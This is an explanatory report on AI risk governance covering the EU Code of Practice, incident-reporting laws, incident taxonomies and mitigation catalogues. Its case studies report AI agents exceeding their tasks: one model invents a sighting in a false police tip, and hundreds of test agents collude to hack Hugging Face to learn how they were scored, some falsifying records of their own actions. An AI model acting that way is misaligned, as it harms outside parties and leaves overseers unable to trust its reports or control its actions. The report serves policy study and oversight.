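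Seven months later, the company merged misalignment and AI research into one area, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes. One possible reason is that a misaligned system doing AI research could sabotage that research, a danger the 2025 paper had already mentioned. The company also began to track some capabilities before they reached the critical thresholds. Misuse remained a separate category, but the company raised its security standard for it to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

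The company has also returned to one of the structural problems that its 2025 paper set aside. *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 changes to labour rules, welfare and taxes that governments could make if AI replaced large numbers of workers. The conditions it considers range from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. The researchers favour a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, along with support for selected industries. All 24 policies respond to the same source of harm, so the researchers had to choose among them by estimating how well each would work as the disruption grew.

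## Sources of systemic risk in the EU's code for general-purpose AI

Google DeepMind chose the categories in its Frontier Safety Framework itself. In the European Union, companies that release the most capable general-purpose models also have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to fulfil this duty. Its chapter on safety and security lists 37 sources of systemic risk, which companies that sign the Code agree to use when they look for dangers in a model.

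The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" limits what the chapter covers. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The overdose in the hospital example would probably not qualify, because much weaker chatbots also give wrong doses.

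### Thirty-seven sources and four risks

Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk source almost exactly as ISO defines a risk source. The sources fall into three groups:

| Group | Meaning | Examples from the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (14 entries) | What a model can do | Attacking computer systems; evading human oversight; using tools |
| Propensities (10) | What a model tends to do | Making up facts; discriminating; colluding with other AI systems |
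| Affordances and other sources (13) | What the model's configuration and surroundings make possible | Access to critical infrastructure; the way the developer releases the model; the number of users |

A model that can write malicious software has a dangerous capability. If it writes such software without being asked, it also has a dangerous propensity. Letting it run programs on the open internet gives it an affordance.

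The MIT scheme's questions about actor, intent and timing play little part in this list. Only one entry, on the balance between attackers and defenders, explicitly mentions malicious people, and most of the others describe the model or the circumstances of its release. That makes sense for a document addressed to developers, who can test what their model does and choose how to release it but have much less influence over who wants to attack a power grid.

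Many of the entries, such as planning far ahead, using tools and understanding images, are also things that customers pay for, so a company could not remove every source on the list and still have a product to sell. An entry therefore gives the company a reason to examine a feature, but only sometimes a reason to remove it. The drafters hope for methods that reduce the danger of biological weapons without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine.

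The list is most useful as a reminder of what companies tend to leave out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and some propensities, and cover affordances and context less systematically. With a common list, a regulator can notice that a company has tested its model's hacking skill but has not considered what other software the model can control. Ziosi and colleagues also relay a warning that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness. Samwald and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, so a company cannot stop looking for other sources once it has worked through all 37 entries.

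The Code separately names four risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents:** for example, a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it resists changes to its goals.
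- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through personalised messages whose influence people cannot detect.

Three of these risks closely match capabilities that the Code lists as sources. For example, it lists "offensive cyber capabilities" as a source and "cyber offence" as a risk, so a company learns little from the source that it couldn't learn from the name of the risk. By contrast, the Code connects loss of control with several sources, including deception, self-replication and misalignment.

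### Cyber offence, from identification to reporting

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at hacking. The Code already names cyber offence as a risk for every signatory, so the company does not need the list of sources to identify it. The company must still write scenarios for this risk, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom.

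At this stage, the sources matter more for risks outside the four. The company must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then examine the nature and sources of each and decide which are systemic. Critch and Russell describe an email helper that slowly made its users anxious. The company would identify its billion users as a source of risk, and perhaps its powers of persuasion. But a fairly weak model could draft such emails, so the company might argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. If that reading is right, the company could identify the sources correctly and still leave the risk out of its systemic risk assessment.

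In the next step, analysis, the company gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past incidents and the abilities of competing models. It then tests its model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects, so the categories of sources help determine what it measures. It works out how an attack might unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can express the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate".

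The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The tiers may also use the model's propensities or estimates of risk. The company also leaves a safety margin in case the model improves, the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. The Code does not set the tiers or the acceptable level of risk.

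Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. Instead of such figures, AI companies usually use capability thresholds, which often don't account for outside factors such as who might attack and how.

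Suppose the company expects its model to enable two extra serious attacks a year, each causing €50 million of damage, and expects its safeguards to prevent nine in ten of them:

2 × €50 million × 0.1 = €10 million of expected damage a year

Someone still has to decide whether the model's benefits make €10 million in damage tolerable. The company decides first, although other people would bear much of the damage, a moral hazard described in the 2026 expert survey.

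A tier based only on capabilities can also leave out many of the factors in the list of sources, such as whether anyone can download the model. The Code partly corrects this by requiring safeguards suited to how the company releases the model.

Samwald and colleagues list many of the same safeguards as Google DeepMind's plan for misuse, along with filtering the training data. They do not match these safeguards to the 37 sources. The company chooses measures that are "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It must not proceed until it has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

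Under the code's security rules, a company's duty can change even if its model does not. Signatories normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but not if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. Moonshot may therefore have released some companies with weaker models from this duty when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker model, but nobody could infer it from that model's sources of risk.

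Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report lets the Office examine the judgements that the list of sources left open. It must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

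The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the four roles involved: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving assurance that the system is adequate. In the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient for larger companies, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, because holding both jobs would create a conflict of interest whatever the source of the danger.

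### Legal status and enforcement

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A company that does not sign may demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

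In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Moonshot and DeepSeek were not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

The safety chapter applies to few of the signatories. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters said they wrote it for about five to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the drafters doubted that this threshold would keep working. A company whose model falls just below the threshold may have none of the chapter's duties, even if the model has many of the listed sources of risk. Deciding whom to regulate therefore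 requires judging size and capability as well as listing dangers.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

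So far, the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other organisations, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the office has to decide which reports to examine closely.

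### Duties that begin with an event

Lawmakers can also base a duty on the harm that occurs instead of its source. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty dosing table or an unlisted source.

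Signatories of the Code must report a serious disruption of infrastructure within two days of learning that their model contributed to it, a death within ten days, and the other harms within 15 days. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't include such breaches, and under the Code's glossary that definition takes priority if the two conflict. A company might therefore dispute whether it has to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

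California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines four types of "critical safety incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after people lose control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

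The two sets of rules bring different events to a regulator's attention:

| Event | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong dose causes a child's seizure | Report, if a covered model contributed | Probably no report |
| The nurse notices the wrong dose in time | No incident report | No report |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet hurt anyone | Probably report | No report |
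| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, without hurting anyone | Probably no incident report | Report, if catastrophic risk has materially increased |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No incident report | No report |

A definition based on harm lets a regulator count victims and discover causes that no one predicted, but the regulator learns about those causes late. Under the Code, the first report describes the chain of events, while the analysis of root causes can wait for later reports, the last of which is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

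California's fourth type can provide a warning before anyone gets hurt. It depends on developers noticing that a model has deceived them and judging how much the risk has grown. A skilled deceiver would make the deception difficult to notice. The type also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, where researchers are most likely to look.

Near misses are not serious incidents, but the AI Office can still learn about them from model reports. A company has to update its model report if a near miss seriously undermines its argument that its risks are acceptable. A regulator could then compare the reports with the incidents. For instance, if many real accidents involved tools that companies had connected to their models, but the reports covered only hacking scores, the regulator would know to ask more about affordances.

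Lawmakers can also change what counts as a safety incident without learning anything new about the sources of risk. An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead, so it can bring a deceptive model to the state's attention before a disaster. The possible causes of that disaster are the same under both versions.

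Other parts of the AI Act start from how people use a system. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions even if the software is accurate, secure and works as its makers intended. The ban reflects a decision about how employers should treat people, so improving the training data would not lift it.

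### Looking for gaps in the law

Classifications can also help lawmakers check what existing rules leave out. MIT used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against the 24 subdomains of its domain taxonomy of AI risks. The same method would work with MIT's other taxonomy, which sorts risks by actor, intent and timing.

The documents most often covered security weaknesses and attacks, governance failures, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare and rights, risks from interactions between AI agents, economic and cultural devaluation, centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

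The result mainly reflects the documents in the collection, which are predominantly English-language proposals from the US government, mostly at federal level. A subject that seems neglected may therefore be well covered in the EU or China. MIT also found that the language model tended to overrate how well documents covered a risk when they used governance language. This error would hide gaps more often than create them, so the low scores may be more reliable than the high ones. Even a correct high score does not prove that there is protection against a risk, because a proposal may never become law and a law may not work.

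Even if no document about AI covers a risk, other laws may. Water rules can limit how much a data centre takes from a river without mentioning AI, and competition law can apply to a company that gains too much power through AI. Before writing a new statute, a legislator would need to find out what existing laws do, how likely and severe the remaining harm is, and whether a new rule would reduce it at a reasonable cost.

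Some gaps may exist because a subject is new. Risks from interacting agents are rarely discussed, both in these documents and in the research that MIT collected for its database. This overlap is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because researchers and officials may both be waiting for enough real cases to study. A government could fund experiments or require companies to report such cases, and leave detailed rules until it knows what they should prevent. The uncertainty about AI welfare is more basic, since lawmakers would first have to consider whether AI systems have any welfare to protect.

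## Two incidents of July 2026 under each classification

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the websites and computers of outside organisations. The companies and independent investigators later published detailed accounts, but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to classify each incident. The same difficulty affects the databases that officials and researchers use to study real cases.

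### How incident databases record causes

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three schemes. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, classifies harms. The other two classify causes. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) records what an AI system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. For example, an entry might give the goal as face recognition, the method as a neural network and the failure as biased data. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, GMF also marks each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful because news reports seldom establish a technical fault. MIT's scheme classifies causes by actor, intent and timing, as does MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

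Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of the three schemes to the whole database. The AI Incident Database does give MIT labels for 988 incidents, which software assigned automatically. The table compares them with the labels that Slattery and colleagues gave to written descriptions of risks:

| Answer | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of written risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 699 | 71% | 42% |
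| Human | 281 | 28% | 38% |
| Other entity | 8 | 1% | 20% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% | 35% |
| Other intent | 12 | 1% | 30% |
| Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% | 13% |
| Post-deployment | 958 | 97% | 62% |
| Other timing | 8 | 1% | 25% |

Almost no incidents are now classified as "Other". Real events are more specific than general warnings, but the software may also have chosen a specific category when the news report did not justify one. The high share of post-deployment incidents is less surprising, since journalists rarely hear about a system's failures before people outside the company use it.

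The figures for actor and intent don't fit together as one might expect. Even if all 281 incidents under "human" and all eight under "other entity" were intentional, that would leave 127 more:

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

At least 127 incidents therefore count as both "AI" and "intentional". The software can be the actor while the intention is the programmer's, as in the database's own example of an intentional risk, an AI system that somebody programmed to deceive. So the count does not mean that AI systems deliberately did harm 127 times.

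*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent evaluator METR, covers 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It scores each case by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. More than half of the cases involved both. The scores don't show what caused the incidents, but they could help a company decide which cases to investigate first.

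### The false tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was about the murder and included a form for submitting tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

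The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when the police looked for it in October, they found that it was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them. They still objected, saying that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

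The police also called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. According to most accounts, the company told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic gives the date as 8 October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside cases in which Claude ran commands on other people's servers, reached restricted data or got around limits on its web access. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. It describes most cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation does not seem to fit the tip, because no restriction blocked Claude. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, but says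 its view may change with further analysis.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal one, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

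Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, which the test's builders had included by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included that check. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so it was not simply a misunderstanding of what they were allowed to do.

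OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Where each incident belongs

Critch and Russell's decision tree and Google DeepMind's areas are meant for far larger harms than these two incidents. The table shows where the incidents would go if scale did not matter, with the most plausible category first.

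| Classification | False police tip | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's pathways | d (mistake after deployment), or c (mistake before deployment) | c, or d for any model already on sale |
| Critch–Russell tree | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Willful indifference, or worse than expected |
| MIT: entity | AI, or human | AI, or human |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional, or intentional | Intentional |
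| MIT: timing | Post-deployment, or pre-deployment | Pre-deployment, or post-deployment |
| DeepMind's areas | Mistake, or misalignment | Misalignment |

Under Yampolskiy's scheme, the tip belongs in cell d if the main fault was the gap in the instructions, because Anthropic wrote the instructions after Haiku was already a product. It belongs in cell c if the main fault was a tendency Haiku acquired in training, such as completing any form it encounters. Neither incident clearly fits the "independently" column, since the agents acted on their own initiative but did not modify themselves.

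The MIT question about the actor also has two answers for the tip. A coder could name AI as the cause because Claude invented a sighting, or humans because Anthropic forgot to rule out submitting forms. The answer on intent depends on which result the coder has in mind, since Claude submitted the form on purpose but, on Anthropic's reading, was not trying to mislead the police.

Whether an incident counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on what the model knew. Anthropic's explanation supports classifying the tip as a mistake, because a model that thinks it is writing sample text does not know that detectives may read it. However, Claude claimed to remember a person it had never seen, and information somewhere in the model might have marked that claim as false. The tip could therefore count as misalignment under DeepMind's very broad definition of knowing. The Hugging Face attack is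 easier to classify, because the agents' own reasoning shows that some of them knew they had gone beyond their task.

The Critch–Russell tree can give a company that tests for a danger a worse-sounding label than one that ignores it, even though testing is a sensible precaution. OpenAI was testing its models for hacking skill, presumably because it thought that skill might be dangerous. If it expected a substantial risk to society but intended no harm, the tree classifies the incident as "willful indifference". A company that had never considered the danger would get the label "worse than expected". "Willful indifference" would be fair if managers knew that the agents might escape and did nothing about it, but the decision to run a test does not establish that.

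### Timing when a model is under test

Haiku counted as deployed under the MIT scheme because it already had end users. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Anthropic sold the model to businesses and developers. The run that produced the tip was different, because no customer had asked for it and only Anthropic was using that combination of model, instructions and web browser.

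A coder will therefore answer "post-deployment" if they classify the model and "pre-deployment" if they classify the test. "Other" is also defensible, because the tip arguably belongs to both stages.

Under the MIT definition, OpenAI's internal model was clearly "pre-deployment" because it had no end users. Yet the attack reached a real company, a kind of harm people usually expect only after release. Journalists have used the conventional label for similar events. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during "pre-deployment" tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

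Three separate facts are involved:

| | False police tip | Hugging Face, internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Could customers already use the model? | Yes | No |
| Was a customer using it in this case? | No | No |
| Could its actions affect outsiders? | Yes | Yes |

The MIT question about timing combines the first two facts and leaves out the third, which matters most to the police and Hugging Face. A regulator who required strong safeguards only after release could miss both incidents, because each came from a developer's own test.

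The other two facts still matter for choosing a remedy. Anthropic's decision to cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet would have prevented the tip, but it does not protect the public from customers' agents. If customers can use Haiku with a web browser, their copies could still fill in the same form. Changes to training might help there if they reach the models customers use.

### Remedies suggested and remedies adopted

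Telling Claude never to submit a form would be an easy way to fill the gap in its instructions, but it might not be enough. Fortune reports that in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's models submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

If Claude took the exercise for a simulation, the company could tell it that the website is real. Anthropic tried something similar while studying a different incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. When Anthropic edited the record of the exercise to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. The result may not carry over to Haiku, which is a different model and had a different task, but it does show that a plausible diagnosis can suggest a remedy that fails.

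Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built a tool to block unwanted actions and said it was changing its training. These measures cover most of what DeepMind would recommend for either a mistake or misalignment, so Anthropic could act without first deciding which label was right.

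Like the hospital's pump limit, turning off the internet works whether the source of the danger is a bad instruction, a habit from training or a hostile goal. But copies of websites may be less realistic, so the company could learn less about how its models behave outside the laboratory.

When Anthropic tested the blocking tool on the cases in its report, the tool stopped all of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. A safeguard designed for one kind of incident can easily miss another. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that intervenes when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It might not have flagged the tip, since Haiku had internet access by design and only filled in a form.

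OpenAI's response was similarly broad. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, says the company took good steps to improve alignment, training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response, but criticises its lack of reflection on its safety culture. "Misalignment" is probably the best label for the attack, but a response that addressed only the models' goals would have left out the faulty tasks, the failed isolation and the week that passed before anyone noticed.

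None of the four classifications records how long an incident went unnoticed. The delay was one of the Philadelphia police's main complaints, and it needs its own remedies, such as checking logs within a day and assigning someone to warn the people affected. These remedies would not have prevented the tip, but they might have mattered a great deal if the website had passed it on and detectives had spent August looking for a witness who did not exist.

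Critch and Russell recommend outside audits for willful indifference. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, reached a similar conclusion without using that label. In a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, Stosz welcomed Anthropic's openness but said the incidents showed the need for independent verification. Whatever caused the incidents, verification is needed because the company holds most of the evidence.

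### Whether people would agree on the labels

Some classifications of AI failures do produce consistent answers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. It sorts them into four categories: infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the models. Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and improved the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. Finally, the team selected 31 incidents to be labelled again independently.

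The two sets of labels agreed about 90% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.89. About 60% of all the faults concerned the inference engine and 20% the infrastructure. If the remaining categories had 10% each, chance alone would produce agreement of about 42%:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

Matching labels on 29 of the 31 incidents, or 93.5%, would then give the reported kappa:

(0.935 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.89

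With so few incidents, the result is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) groups 150 failures of systems built from several AI components into 23 kinds. Two researchers coded each incident, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling the codes. That figure probably overstates how well two people who had not conferred would agree.

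We can infer little from these results about how consistently people would apply the MIT questions or Yampolskiy's pathways to news reports. The Microsoft engineers knew the service and had its logs and internal reviews. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with an already documented root cause, and excluded organisational failures such as too few staff on call. In both studies, much of the work of finding the cause was done before the labelling began. Someone reading a newspaper article about the police tip has to choose between a gap in the instructions, a habit from training and poor supervision, often without the evidence to rule any of them out.

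A rule can also get coders to agree without settling the cause. When a Microsoft incident had several contributing factors, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in its summary. Coders who applied this rule to the tip would answer "human" if the summary began with the instructions and "AI" if it began with the invented sighting. They might agree perfectly, but their label would depend on the order of the summary.

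Kappa would be especially hard to interpret for timing. In the AI Incident Database, 97% of the labelled incidents are post-deployment, and two coders who each applied that label 97% of the time would agree on about 94% of incidents by chance. If they agreed on 95%, kappa would be only about 0.15. The few disagreements might well be cases like the police tip, where a regulator would most want a reliable answer.

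Narrow categories can also name a fault precisely enough to suggest a repair, whereas "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" is too broad to do so. Paul and Nandy use "integration failures" for cases in which one component passes data to another in a form that the second misreads. In a test system, checking the data's format at every handover eliminated 92% of these failures. But no single measure dealt with more than 40% of the 23 kinds of failure, and the researchers had to run experiments to find out how well each measure worked.

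### The information needed to establish a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes rather than a single one. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. These errors are closest to the incident in the chain, and system and contextual factors make them more likely.

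The police tip may involve all three groups of factors. Training may have made Haiku too ready to complete forms. The task gave it a working browser and incomplete rules, and sent it to random pages. Haiku may then have failed to understand that the form led to real detectives. Ezell and colleagues accept that some factors fit more than one group, and advise analysts to choose the group that best helps them find a correction.

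These explanations are only hypotheses until somebody tests them. Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that investigators need:

- **Activity logs** record the user's requests, the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Haiku's reasoning just before it submitted the form might show whether it thought anyone would read the tip.
- **System documentation and access** reveal how the developers trained and instructed the agent, and let investigators run it again. They could repeat the test with forms forbidden, or with a clear statement that the page was real, and count how often the model still submitted a tip.
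- **Information about tools** shows what the agent could reach and what its tools told it. It would show, for instance, whether the browser had any setting that could have blocked the form.

Public incident databases seldom contain this evidence, because reporting is voluntary and the material may be private or commercially sensitive. Even a developer with full access may struggle to identify the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

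The Hugging Face investigation had much better evidence than a news report could provide. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

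The transcripts were not completely trustworthy. The agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. To find out what such an agent did, investigators therefore need a separate record that the agent cannot change.

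## Catalogues of mitigations and of what is done after incidents

Anthropic responded to the false police tip with several mitigations at once. Researchers have started to catalogue such mitigations, as Slattery and colleagues catalogued risks. A policymaker might hope to find the source of a danger in the risk catalogue and the matching remedy in the mitigation catalogue.

### 831 mitigations in four groups

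*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, academic papers, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and a California bill. Several of the researchers also worked on MIT's risk database. They tried using language models to extract the mitigations, but the models sometimes missed items, merged several into one or made some up, so people did the final extraction.

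The team tried sorting a first batch of mitigations in five ways: by stage of risk management, by stage in the AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the mitigation changes the technology or people's behaviour. Combining the system's stage of life with the split between technology and behaviour fit the most mitigations, so the team built on that. An earlier account of the work, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), adds that the team tried to group mitigations that similar people would carry out, at a similar stage or by a similar process. The groups therefore help a company assign the work, but they do not show which danger the work would reduce.

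| Group | Mitigations | Subgroups | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 7 | A risk committee on the board; an anonymous channel for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | 4 | Watermarks on AI-made images; multi-factor logins to protect a model's weights |
| Operational process | 295 | 6 | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws; a release to gradually more users |
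| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 6 | A published description of a model's limitations; a way for users to appeal |

The database's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives examples for every subgroup, such as treating each update to a model as a new deployment. That would suit the hospital if an update had introduced the faulty dosing table. But the hospital's pump limit and night-shift pharmacist have no obvious subgroup, because both change the ward, not the chatbot. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their documents focus on organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems, and cover buyers, users and regulators less.

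Sixteen mitigations did not fit any of the subgroups. Some, such as a "safety-first culture", describe a condition of the whole organisation, which nobody can introduce as a single measure.

The counts are a poor guide to importance, as the team warns. Testing and auditing has 127 entries and risk management has 125, while model alignment has nine. "Risk management" is also a very loose label. It covers both assessing a laboratory's safety framework and checking a product before buying it, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative worries that a company could do almost anything about risk and claim to be managing it.

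### Matching mitigations to risks

Saeri and colleagues call matching the mitigations to risks a "critical next step". Seven of their 13 documents, which supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, already link the two explicitly in some way. However, the documents use different terms, and a link may not be very informative. For example, one document links the risk of an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human ones to the mitigation "implement AI alignment validation system", which, taken alone, amounts to advice to check for the problem.

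*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) compares remedies directly. It reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 mitigations against four systemic risks. The mitigations can be ranked from these ratings, but the ranking reflects expert opinion, and the researchers call for empirical evidence of what works.

Nobody appears to have completed the matching in 2026. Several of the MIT researchers came closest in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked experts to judge 24 risks under two scenarios. The experts thought that if organisations and governments continued their existing practices, 18 of the risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments instead adopted "pragmatic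 mitigations", the experts put only five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. The experts judged the mitigations as a package, so we cannot tell from their answers which ones a government should adopt first.

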